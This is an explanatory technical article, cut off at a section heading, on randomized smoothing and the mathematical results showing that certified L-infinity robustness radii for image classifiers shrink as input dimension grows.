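# Impossibility results on certified radii for randomized smoothing in high dimensions

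## What does randomized smoothing certify, and how large is the radius for images?

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably stable. It runs any classifier, such as a neural network, on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent class. If that class wins by a large enough margin, one can prove that no small change to the input would alter the result.

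Researchers have documented since 2013 that an attacker can take an image that a network labels correctly, add a change too slight for a person to see, and obtain a wrong label. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Many groups trained networks to withstand known attacks, but other groups broke most of those defences with stronger ones. Randomized smoothing instead aims to prove that no attack up to a stated size, called the certified radius, can change the label. Since 2020 theorists have shown that for some kinds of perturbation this radius must shrink as the input dimension grows, whatever noise one adds. Their argument starts from the case that works well, Gaussian noise against perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

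### Measuring a perturbation

To a classifier an image is a list of d numbers, one per colour channel per pixel, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity). CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, so d = 3,072. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and the usual crop of 224 × 224 pixels gives d = 150,528. A perturbation δ is another list of d numbers, which the attacker adds to the image. The Lp norm measures its size:

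‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the Lp norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. With p = 2, it is ordinary Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the largest absolute change to any coordinate, which is the L-infinity norm.

A perturbation that changes one number in an image from 0 to 1 has size 1 in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, but the norms differ greatly when a perturbation changes every number. Adding 8/255 to every number in an ImageNet image, which is eight steps on the usual scale of 256 intensity levels, gives a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.03, an L2 norm of 12.2 and an L1 norm of about 4,700. People in computer vision mostly worry about this second kind of perturbation. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) call L-infinity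 the most standard threat model and say that attacks of 8 and 16 intensity levels have received the most attention.

### The Gaussian certificate

The original classifier, the one that sees the noisy copies, is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier is the one that outputs the class the base classifier returns most often under noise, and the smoothing distribution is the probability distribution from which the noise comes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took the simplest candidate: independent Gaussian noise of mean zero and standard deviation σ on every coordinate. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier returns the top class on the input x plus noise. If p_A is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at x + δ for every δ whose L2 norm is below

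R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a fraction p of the distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p). Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9, and 2.33 at 0.99, and goes to infinity as p approaches 1. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58. A perturbation of L2 length 1 can move one pixel value across its whole range, or a thousand pixel values by 8 levels each.

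A slightly sharper version also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up class, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). In practice people replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which gives the formula above. This loses little because, as Cohen and colleagues observed, the votes that don't go to the top class tend to go to a single other class. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) and *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) both still start from this formula.

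Why this radius and no other? Consider what the attacker does to the noisy copies. Before the attack they form a Gaussian cloud around x, and afterwards the same cloud sits around x + δ. The base classifier assigns the top class to some region of the input space, and all one has is that the region holds a fraction p_A of the first cloud. The worst region is the one that holds the least of the second cloud. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original one is exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²), which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the attack. To lose as much as possible, the region should collect its share from the points where this ratio is smallest, that is, from everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Suppose some other region with the same p_A did worse. It would have to leave out points behind the boundary and include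 points beyond it, and exchanging the second set for the first would keep p_A as it was and lower the probability after the attack. This exchange is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians have used since 1933 to find the best test between two hypotheses. The worst case is therefore a half-space classifier, one that splits the input space with a single flat boundary. Under attack its probability for the top class falls to

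Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

and this passes one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved the same result another way in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They showed that Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance the input moves. The majority cannot flip until Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls to zero, so an attacker must move the input by at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The half-space is again the extreme case, where Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes at the full rate. The paper also gives a cruder bound on how fast p_A itself changes, which never certifies a radius above 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote.

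The radius R is tight. For every perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues give a base classifier with the same p_A whose smoothed version changes its answer. The largest set of perturbations that can be certified from p_A alone is therefore an L2 ball of radius R. A certificate that uses only the class probabilities under the smoothing noise is an information-limited certificate.

A smoothed classifier's true robust radius may be much larger than its certified radius R. The two are equal if the base classifier is a half-space classifier, because smoothing then changes nothing and R is the exact distance to the boundary. But Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional base classifier that returns the wrong class only on a strip that is centred on the input and contains just under half of the noise. The strip contains less of the noise when the input moves in either direction,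 so the smoothed classifier is correct everywhere. Yet p_A at the centre is barely above one half, so the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof also requires p_A to be the probability of a fixed event under the full noise. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some of the noisy copies, such as those on which the network is unsure, and count votes among the rest. If a system discards nine in ten copies and nine in ten of the remaining copies agree on a label, it reports a probability of 0.9, but the probability that a copy is kept and given that label is only 0.09. The paper gives a small example with σ = 1 in which the reported share yields a radius of 0.19 although the label changes at a distance of 0.1. It also reports real label changes inside such radii for a filter that others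 had released. Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes the problem.

### From L2 to the other norms

A certificate in L2 implies one in every other norm, and the exchange rate is where the dimension comes in. For p of 2 or more, the inequality between power means states that the root mean square of a list of numbers is at most its mean of order p:

((1/d) Σ|δᵢ|²)^(1/2) ≤ ((1/d) Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

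Multiplying both sides by √d gives ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2−1/p) ‖δ‖_p. In other words, an Lp ball of radius r fits inside an L2 ball of radius r·d^(1/2−1/p). If the L2 certificate covers the larger ball it covers the smaller one, so the Lp radius is

R_p = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) / d^(1/2−1/p)

which is the form in which Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, state it. At p = 2 the exponent is zero and the dimension drops out. At p = 4 the divisor is 7.4 for CIFAR-10 and 19.7 for ImageNet. For L-infinity it is √d, or 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. (For p = 1 nothing is lost, since the L2 norm of a perturbation never exceeds its L1 norm.)

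This conversion is tight for Gaussian noise, even though much of the ball lies outside the cube inscribed in it. The two sides of the inequality are equal when all the entries of δ have the same magnitude, so the corners of the L-infinity cube touch the L2 sphere, and the worst-case half-space for a corner is a valid base classifier. One example is a classifier that uses only the average brightness of the image. Noise with σ = 0.25 on each of 150,528 coordinates nearly cancels in the average, leaving a standard deviation of 0.25/388, or about 0.0006. An attacker who brightens every coordinate by 8/255 shifts the average by 0.031, which is 49 of these standard deviations, so the noise gives this classifier almost no protection against the attack.

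Converting L2 certificates to L-infinity still gives useful certificates on small images when the radius is small. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images against L-infinity perturbations of 2/255, which required an L2 radius of only 0.435. This beat the best earlier L-infinity certificates of any kind. On ImageNet they had to use a smaller L-infinity radius of 1/255, which still requires an L2 radius of 1.5.

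The attack and the certificate can also use different norms outside image recognition. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) presents a defence for systems that flag malicious network traffic. The attacker has an L-infinity budget of up to 0.30 in normalized units, but the certificate is in L2. The paper explicitly cautions against treating the L2 certificate as full protection against the L-infinity attack.

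### The cap that sampling sets

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it is estimated by running the network on copies of the image with random noise added. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to bound its probability from below with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence bound for proportions. They accept a failure probability α of 0.001 per image. If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

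The radius is finite even when all n copies return the same class. If the true p_A were below α^(1/n), the chance of a unanimous vote would be below α, so α^(1/n) is the highest lower bound on p_A that one may claim. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹ of it is 3.81, so no image can receive an L2 radius above about 3.8σ.

The cap is visible as a cliff in the 2019 measurements. These report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 it is 25% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1, since the cap is 0.95. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 it is 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2, since the cap is 1.91. (The summary table in the same paper credits σ = 0.5 with 19% at radius 2, which cannot be right. The detailed results give that figure to σ = 1.)

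Using a hundred times as many copies per image, ten million in all, would raise the cap only from 3.81σ to 4.83σ. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies on a 2019 graphics card, so ten million would take about three hours. Park and colleagues estimate that certifying the 50,000 images of an ImageNet test set at 110 seconds each would take over 1,500 hours of computing. According to Lin and colleagues, 10,000 to 100,000 copies per image remain typical, and much current work aims to reduce that number. Park and colleagues trained a second network to predict the outcome of the vote in a single pass, and stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy that sampling gives. This reduces the computation, but the radius is still σΦ⁻¹ of a probability, and the L-infinity radius still requires dividing by √d.

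### The L-infinity radii for images

Combining the cap with the conversion gives the largest L-infinity radius that Gaussian smoothing can certify for an image at each noise level. The table lists this radius in units of 1/255, along with the radius at two less extreme values of p_A. The last column gives the accuracy without attack of the smoothed classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained in 2019.

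| Data set | σ | Largest L2 radius | Largest L-infinity radius (/255) | L-infinity radius at p_A = 0.99 (/255) | L-infinity radius at p_A = 0.9 (/255) | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 1.91 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 3.81 | 17.5 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 47% |
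| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 1.91 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 57% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 3.81 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 44% |

At σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, the certified L-infinity radius is smaller than one eight-bit intensity level, even when the network gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies. An eight-bit image cannot store a change that small, so the certificate does not rule out any attack saved in that format.

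Certifying the usual L∞ target of 8/255 on ImageNet requires an L2 radius of 12.2, and therefore σ of about 3.2 if the vote is unanimous and about 9.5 if p_A is 0.9. Even the smaller σ is more than three times the whole range from black to white, which has width 1. On CIFAR-10 the L2 radius is 1.74, and σ must be about 0.46 for a unanimous vote and 1.4 at p_A = 0.9. These noise levels are high but not absurd, since the 2019 classifier was still right two times in three with noise of 0.5.

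For a fixed p_A, R grows with σ, but p_A falls as σ rises because the base classifier has to recognize a noisier image. The last column shows the resulting loss of ordinary accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still treats the trade-off between certified accuracy and certified radius as fundamental to the method, and tries to ease it by varying the noise level from input to input. Larger images do tolerate somewhat more noise per pixel, as Cohen and colleagues argued, but how much more on real data has to be measured.

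### Is the Gaussian to blame?

The factor √d came out of a calculation about one smoothing distribution. To ask the same question about any distribution one needs a measure of how much a shift disturbs the noise, and the usual choice is the total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q it is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

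The total variation distance between two distributions runs from 0, when they coincide, to 1, when they do not overlap. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) gives its exact value for two Gaussians with the same covariance. For smoothing noise and a copy of it shifted by δ, the distance is 2Φ(‖δ‖₂/(2σ)) − 1. A shift of length σ gives 0.38, and a shift of 2σ gives 0.68. For the ImageNet attack of 8/255 on every coordinate, with σ = 1, the distance is 1 to within about one part in a billion.

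An information-limited certificate cannot cover a shift if the distance between the original and shifted noise distributions is near 1. In that case, some event is almost certain under the original noise and almost impossible under the shifted noise, and a base classifier that returns the top class exactly when that event occurs will have a p_A near 1 at x and near 0 after the attack. A smoothing distribution that protects every base classifier against a set of perturbations must therefore overlap substantially with each of its shifted copies. This requirement applies to any smoothing distribution, and one with heavier tails, or with a shape fitted to the cube instead of the sphere, might conceivably meet it more efficiently than a Gaussian.

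Cohen and colleagues found that Gaussian noise certifies exactly an L2 ball, and they suspected that other smoothing distributions would lead to "similarly natural robustness guarantees" for other norms. Blum and colleagues took this up as an open problem. They noted that other researchers had already obtained guarantees for p below 2, using Laplace noise for L1 and a discrete distribution for changes to a limited number of pixels. For p above 2, including L-infinity, the best known radius was the Gaussian radius divided by d^(1/2−1/p), and it was unclear whether a different distribution could remove that divisor.

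## Can noise with a different shape beat the Gaussian?

If the noise is independent across coordinates, a different shape can improve the L-infinity radius by at most a constant factor, and that advantage vanishes as the dimension grows. Kumar and colleagues proved the constant-factor limit in 2020 for i.i.d. noise, which is drawn independently from the same one-dimensional distribution for every coordinate. Gaussian noise, Laplace noise and uniform noise in a cube are all i.i.d.

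One base classifier is enough to prove an upper limit on an information-limited certificate, provided it has the given p_A and p_B and its smoothed version changes its prediction at that distance. Kumar and colleagues chose one that depends only on the sum of the coordinates, much like the average-brightness classifier that made the Gaussian conversion tight.

### The bound for symmetric i.i.d. noise

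Suppose the noise on each coordinate has a continuous distribution, symmetric about zero, with standard deviation σ, and suppose p_A is at least one half. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the largest certifiable Lp radius satisfies

R_p ≤ σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2−1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B)

In the proof, the input x is at the origin and S is the sum of the d noise values. These values are independent, so their variances add and S has standard deviation σ√d. The proof uses thresholds s_A and s_B such that S is at most s_A with probability p_A and at least s_B with probability p_B. The base classifier returns the top class wherever the coordinates sum to s_A or less, the runner-up wherever they sum to s_B or more, and other classes in between. With noise added to x, it therefore returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B.

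The attacker adds the same small amount ε to every coordinate, which raises the sum by εd. The top class now has probability P(S ≤ s_A − εd), and the runner-up has P(S ≥ s_B − εd), which by symmetry equals P(S ≤ εd − s_B). The two are equal when εd = (s_A + s_B)/2, and beyond that point the runner-up wins. Since the perturbation has Lp norm εd^(1/p),

R_p ≤ (s_A + s_B) / (2d^(1−1/p))

This is the half-space bound. (With two classes the thresholds coincide and the classifier is an ordinary half-space classifier.) The curse of dimensionality already appears here, because the attack shifts the sum in proportion to d while the noise spreads it only in proportion to √d.

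It remains to limit the thresholds. Chebyshev's inequality states that a variable with mean zero and variance V exceeds s in absolute value with probability at most V/s². S has variance dσ² and is symmetric, so each tail gets half of that:

P(S ≥ s) ≤ dσ²/(2s²)

Setting s = s_B makes the left side equal to p_B, so s_B ≤ σ√d/√(2p_B). Similarly, s_A ≤ σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)). Substituting both into the half-space bound gives the theorem.

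The bound has the same power of d as the Gaussian certificate, so changing the noise can change only the constant factor. For p below 2 the exponent is positive, so the bound grows with d and is too weak to be useful.

### How far above the Gaussian is the bound?

For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, both square-root terms are 10, so Theorem 1 bounds the L-infinity radius at 0.25 × 20/(2√2 × 55.4) = 0.032, or 8.1/255. Gaussian noise certifies 2.7/255. ImageNet has 49 times as many coordinates, which makes both radii a seventh as large, so the bound is 1.2/255 and the Gaussian radius is 0.4/255. Even if some i.i.d. noise reached the bound, its ImageNet certificate would cover a change of only one intensity level per coordinate.

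The ceiling is much looser when the vote is nearly unanimous. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance, and it allows tails that shrink no faster than 1/s². Theorem 2 of the same paper uses more information about the noise. It covers the generalized Gaussian family, whose density on each coordinate is proportional to exp(−(|z|/b)^q) with shape q of at least 1. Laplace noise has q = 1, Gaussian noise has q = 2, and uniform noise is the limit as q goes to infinity. The construction with the two thresholds is unchanged, but the tail estimate is now the Chernoff bound, which holds for every t > 0:

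P(S ≥ s) ≤ e^(−ts) × (E[e^(tZ)])^d

Here Z is the noise on one coordinate. Kumar and colleagues bound E[e^(tZ)] by a geometric series in t²σ², with a constant that holds for every q of at least 1, and then choose t to make the estimate small. The result is s_B ≤ 4σ√(d ln(1/p_B)), with the matching estimate for s_A, and so

R_p ≤ 2σ / d^(1/2−1/p) × (√ln(1/(1 − p_A)) + √ln(1/p_B))

The theorem requires p_B and 1 − p_A to be larger than e^(−d/4). For CIFAR-10 this threshold is e^(−768), so any values large enough to measure satisfy the condition.

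The table compares the two ceilings with the Gaussian certificate on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with p_B = 1 − p_A. Entries are L-infinity radii in units of 1/255. The last column uses the highest p_A that can be established from 100,000 noisy copies.

| | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian certificate | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Ceiling from Theorem 1 | 2.6 | 8.1 | 25.7 | 98 |
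| Ceiling from Theorem 2 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

Theorem 1 gives the lower ceiling until p_A reaches about 0.994, and Theorem 2 gives the lower one after that. The ceiling from Theorem 1 is always at least 1.74 times the Gaussian certificate, and the ratio for Theorem 2 falls towards 2√2, or about 2.8, as p_A approaches 1. So the theorems alone leave open whether noise with a different shape could double or triple the Gaussian radius.

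### The remaining gap comes from Chebyshev's inequality

A variable reaches Chebyshev's bound only if all its probability sits at zero and at two points ±s. The sum of thousands of independent noise values looks nothing like that. By the central limit theorem, S divided by σ√d approaches a standard normal variable as d grows, for any fixed noise law with finite variance. Kumar and colleagues give this as the intuition behind their proof, but they use Chebyshev's inequality because it holds in every dimension. If one takes the limit instead, the thresholds become

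s_A ≈ σ√d · Φ⁻¹(p_A) and s_B ≈ −σ√d · Φ⁻¹(p_B)

and the half-space bound becomes

R_p ≤ σ / (2d^(1/2−1/p)) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This equals the Gaussian certificate, including the constant. The factor of three in the example therefore disappears, and in high dimension no fixed i.i.d. noise beats the Gaussian by any constant factor at the same σ, p_A and p_B. Images have enough coordinates for this limit to apply. With uniform or Laplace noise on the 3,072 coordinates of CIFAR-10, the half-space bound at p_A = 0.99 matches the Gaussian certificate to about one part in ten thousand.

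The limit depends on several assumptions, only some of which Theorem 1 needs. The noise law must stay the same as d grows. A designer could choose a different law for each d, such as one that adds almost no noise to each coordinate except for a huge spike with probability 1/d. The sum of such noise does not become Gaussian, but the noise protects poorly, because an attack that shifts every coordinate is easy to detect on the coordinates with almost no noise. The probabilities p_A and p_B must also stay fixed, because the normal approximation is least accurate far out in the tails. With heavy-tailed noise and a p_A of 0.99993, a few thousand coordinates may be too few for the approximation to be accurate.

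Both the limit and Theorem 1 assume finite variance. Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, looks like a way out, because the sum of d independent Cauchy variables spreads in proportion to d and keeps pace with the attack. The half-space bound then does not shrink at all. However, a different base classifier defeats this noise. Let it count how many coordinates lie above their original value at x, and return the top class unless the count is unusually high. Without an attack the count is d/2 on average, with standard deviation √d/2. Adding ε to every coordinate raises the average by about εd·f(0), where f(0) is the density of the noise at zero. With two classes the answer flips when

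ε = Φ⁻¹(p_A) / (2f(0)√d)

so the radius shrinks as 1/√d again. The argument works for any fixed i.i.d. noise whose density is continuous and positive at zero, whatever its variance.

### The exact limit for smooth noise

For Laplace noise, the counting classifier is the worst case. Laplace noise of standard deviation σ has f(0) = 1/(√2σ), so the formula gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√(2d), which is 71% of the Gaussian radius. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derived the same value as a certificate in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*.

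The quantity that decides such cases is the Fisher information of the noise, I = ∫ f′(z)²/f(z) dz, where f is the density on one coordinate. It measures how strongly a small shift changes the density. The worst base classifier, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, sorts points by the ratio of the shifted density to the original one. When the attacker adds ε to every coordinate, the logarithm of this ratio is a sum of d small independent terms, and for smooth noise it approaches a Gaussian variable with variance dIε². The problem then becomes the Gaussian one with σ replaced by 1/√I, and the L-infinity radius tends to

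Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(I·d)

The Cramér–Rao inequality gives I ≥ 1/σ² for the Fisher information I of noise with variance σ², with equality only for the Gaussian. The Gaussian therefore has the largest certified radius among smooth i.i.d. noises with the same variance.

Researchers in differential privacy have studied the same question. They add noise to the answers to database queries to hide whether a particular person's record is in the data. As in randomized smoothing, the guarantee depends on how hard it is to tell the noise distribution from a shifted copy of itself. *Ensuring Privacy with Constrained Additive Noise by Minimizing Fisher Information* (2018) shows that the Gaussian minimizes Fisher information for a given loss in the quality of the answer. In *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering*, Dong, Su and Zhang (2021) proved that a large class of noises, including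 some with dependent coordinates, give the same privacy as Gaussian noise in high dimension, with the strength of the privacy set by the Fisher information. Their numerical curves are already close to the Gaussian limit in 30 dimensions.

Their theorem excludes a vanishing fraction of the directions in which the answer can shift, because a shift along a single coordinate is a one-dimensional problem however large d is. The corners of the L-infinity cube are also a vanishing fraction of directions, so the theorem does not settle the L-infinity question for dependent noise, though for i.i.d. noise one can treat the corner directly, as above. The theorem also requires finite Fisher information, which rules out noise with a sharp edge.

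### Why sharp edges do worse

Uniform noise is i.i.d. and has finite variance, so Theorem 1 covers it, but its true radius is far below that ceiling. Let the noise on each coordinate be uniform between −b and b, so that the noisy copies fill a cube around x. Take a base classifier that returns the top class inside this cube and another class everywhere else. Without an attack p_A is 1. After the attacker adds ε to every coordinate, a noisy copy remains inside the original cube with probability (1 − ε/(2b))^d, which falls below one half once ε exceeds 2b(1 − 2^(−1/d)). This is less than 2b/d. Theorem 4 of Kumar and colleagues gives the general form:

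R_p < 2b / d^(1−1/p)

The cube's half-width is b = √3σ, so its L-infinity radius is below 2√3σ/d, however confident the vote is. This is smaller than the Gaussian's radius by a factor of about √d. The cube also weakens the L2 certificate, whose radius now shrinks as 1/√d, and only the L1 radius does not depend on d.

Suppose an attacker shifts every CIFAR-10 coordinate by 2.7/255, about the largest such shift that Gaussian noise can certify against at σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99. With uniform noise of the same variance, each coordinate has a 1.2% chance of landing outside the cube that the noise covers around the original input. About 37 of the 3,072 coordinates will land outside, and the chance that none does is about one in 10¹⁶. A single coordinate outside the cube proves that the input has moved. With smooth noise, each coordinate gives only weak evidence of the shift, and the total must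 be large enough to distinguish from random variation of order √d.

In statistical terms, the base classifier has to estimate the centre of the noise. With d Gaussian samples, the average is accurate to within about σ/√d. With uniform samples, the midpoint between the largest and smallest samples is far more accurate, with an error of order b/d.

Theorem 5 concerns uniform noise inside an L1 ball of radius b, the set of points whose absolute coordinates sum to at most b. The coordinates of this noise are not independent. The attacker moves only the first coordinate, by ε. If w lies in both the original ball and the shifted one, then max(|w₁|, |w₁ − ε|) plus the absolute values of the other coordinates is at most b. That maximum equals |w₁ − ε/2| + ε/2, so w lies in an L1 ball of radius b − ε/2 centred halfway between the two. The overlap is therefore at most a fraction (1 − ε/(2b))^d of the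 volume, as for the cube, and any certified ε must be below 2b/d. This bound holds for every norm, because a perturbation of one coordinate has the same size in all of them.

Kumar and colleagues describe this as an even worse dependence on d, but the comparison is misleading because b is the radius of the whole ball. The standard deviation on each coordinate is about √2·b/d, so at a fixed σ the bound 2b/d does not depend on the dimension. For example, noise of 0.25 on every CIFAR-10 coordinate requires b to be about 543, which gives a bound of 0.35, or 90/255. However, the attack that matters for L-infinity shifts all the coordinates. In high dimension the coordinates of this noise behave almost like independent Laplace variables, so the counting classifier lowers the ceiling to roughly the Laplace value, 1.9/255 at p_A = 0.99.

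### Matching the noise to the attack

Laplace noise fits L1 perturbations and Gaussian noise fits L2, so by analogy, noise whose level sets (surfaces of constant density) are cubes ought to suit L-infinity. Yang and colleagues analyzed this noise, with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖_∞/λ), and obtained an L-infinity radius of λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))). Although d does not appear in this formula, a standard deviation of σ on each coordinate requires λ ≈ √3σ/d, so at a fixed σ the radius again shrinks as 1/d.

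The table lists L-infinity radii for several noise shapes at σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, in units of 1/255. The rows for q = 4 and q = 8 follow from the Fisher information that Dong and colleagues computed, and the other non-Gaussian rows follow from the formulas of Yang and colleagues.

| Smoothing distribution | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.7 | 0.38 |
| Generalized Gaussian, q = 4 | 2.3 | 0.33 |
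| Laplace | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| Generalized Gaussian, q = 8 | 1.7 | 0.24 |
| Uniform in an L2 ball | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| Exponential with cubic level sets | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| Uniform in a cube | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The closer the level sets come to a cube, the smaller the radius. Yang and colleagues explain why with a result about crystals. Suppose the noise is uniform in a convex set of volume 1 and is shifted by a small vector v. The volume that leaves the set is the length of v times the area of the set's shadow in the direction of v. For p_A slightly above one half, the certified radius is inversely proportional to the largest such volume over all allowed attacks, so the best set minimizes that volume.

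The worst L-infinity attacks point toward the corners of the cube, and a cube's projection along those directions is very large. When a cube of volume 1 shifts equally along every coordinate, volume initially leaves its original position at a rate of d per unit of shift in each coordinate. For a ball of the same volume, the rate is about 1.65√d. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the rate is 3,072 for the cube and about 91 for the ball.

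The set that minimizes the worst shadow is called the Wulff Crystal, after George Wulff, who proposed in 1901 that a crystal takes the shape with the least surface energy for its volume. For a given attack set, it is the sum of the line segments from the origin to each corner of the set. This gives a cube for L1 attacks and a ball for L2 attacks. For L-infinity attacks, it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces, in three. In higher dimensions, it is a polytope built from the 2^d sign vectors, which has no simpler description and is hard to sample from.

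Sampling from the crystal gains almost nothing over the Gaussian. Yang and colleagues show that the crystal lies between a ball and a copy of that ball shrunk by a factor of √2. By a heuristic calculation, which they checked numerically in moderately large dimensions, its worst shadow approaches that of a ball of equal volume as d grows. The Gaussian's level sets are balls, so they are already nearly the best for L-infinity.

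Their optimality theorem extends the result beyond uniform noise. Among symmetric, reasonably smooth densities whose level sets enclose the same volumes, the one with crystal-shaped level sets loses the least probability under a small shift when p_A is one half. The theorem holds the volumes fixed, which controls the variance only indirectly, and it does not cover inputs where one class wins the vote by a wide margin.

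The shape of the noise matters a great deal for L1, where the Wulff crystal is a cube. Yang and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L1 radius of 2 from 26% with Laplace noise to 42% with uniform noise. So the failure for L-infinity does not carry over to L1.

### Is there any gain left in practice?

All these comparisons hold σ, p_A and p_B fixed. A different shape might still help if the network recognized images better under it. Kumar and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the shape had almost no effect on p_A at a fixed σ. Yang and colleagues found that convolutional networks, but not a fully connected network, were more accurate under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise of the same variance. For L-infinity on CIFAR-10, that advantage would have to make up for a radius about 55 times smaller than the Gaussian's.

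Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, reported a modest improvement over the Gaussian. They argued that noise should be more concentrated near the image, because nearly all Gaussian noise in high dimension lies in a thin shell at distance about σ√d from it. For L-infinity their density is proportional to ‖z‖_∞^(−k) · exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)). The first factor concentrates the noise near the image, and the Gaussian factor keeps the level sets from becoming cubes. On CIFAR-10 this raised certified accuracy from 25% to 32% at radius 8/255 and from 58% to 60% at 2/255. Interpolating between the tested radii gives a certified radius 15 to 40% larger at the same accuracy. On ImageNet neither their noise nor the Gaussian gave a non-trivial certificate.

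Yang and colleagues doubt the thin-shell argument. In their calculations for L1 and L2, concentrating the noise at the origin only reduced the radius at a given variance. Whether or not they are right, Theorem 1 allows a gain of this size, and its proof also applies to the noise of Zhang and colleagues. The proof uses independence only to add up the variances, which requires only that the coordinates be uncorrelated. They are uncorrelated under any density that is unchanged when the sign of any one coordinate flips. The theorem also holds when the variance differs between coordinates, with σ² replaced by the average variance. Designers have since turned to noise of that kind. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), for example, gives each input dimension its own noise parameters.

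Kumar and colleagues concluded that the field should develop input-dependent noise, which their theorems do not cover. Their theorems also do not cover correlated noise with an arbitrary joint distribution, for which Blum and colleagues proved a lower bound on the variance.

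## How much noise must any distribution add to resist L-infinity attacks?

To protect every base classifier against L-infinity changes of size ε, a smoothing distribution must add noise to the average pixel with a standard deviation at least proportional to ε√d. Blum and colleagues proved this in 2020 for every distribution on the input space, including skewed noise and noise with any correlation across pixels, which the bounds for i.i.d. noise do not cover. Their theorem bounds the noise needed for a given radius, whereas Kumar and colleagues bounded the radius that given noise can certify.

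### What the guarantee asks for

The score gap at an input is p_A − p_B, the top class's lead over the runner-up. Blum and colleagues write δ for a threshold on this gap and v for the perturbation. A smoothing distribution gives (ε, δ)-robustness in some norm if, for every base classifier and every input whose gap exceeds δ, the smoothed prediction stays the same under every v of size at most ε. With two classes, δ = 0.5 covers every input on which the top class gets more than 75% of the vote. A smaller δ is a stronger requirement because it also covers inputs with closer votes.

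For Gaussian noise the exact cost follows from the certificate of Cohen and colleagues. Among inputs with gap δ, the certified L2 radius is smallest when p_A and p_B lie symmetrically around one half, where it equals σΦ⁻¹((1+δ)/2). An L-infinity attack of size ε has L2 length up to ε√d, so the guarantee holds exactly when

σ ≥ ε√d / Φ⁻¹((1+δ)/2)

The question is how far below this another distribution could go.

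### Every allowed shift must be hard to detect

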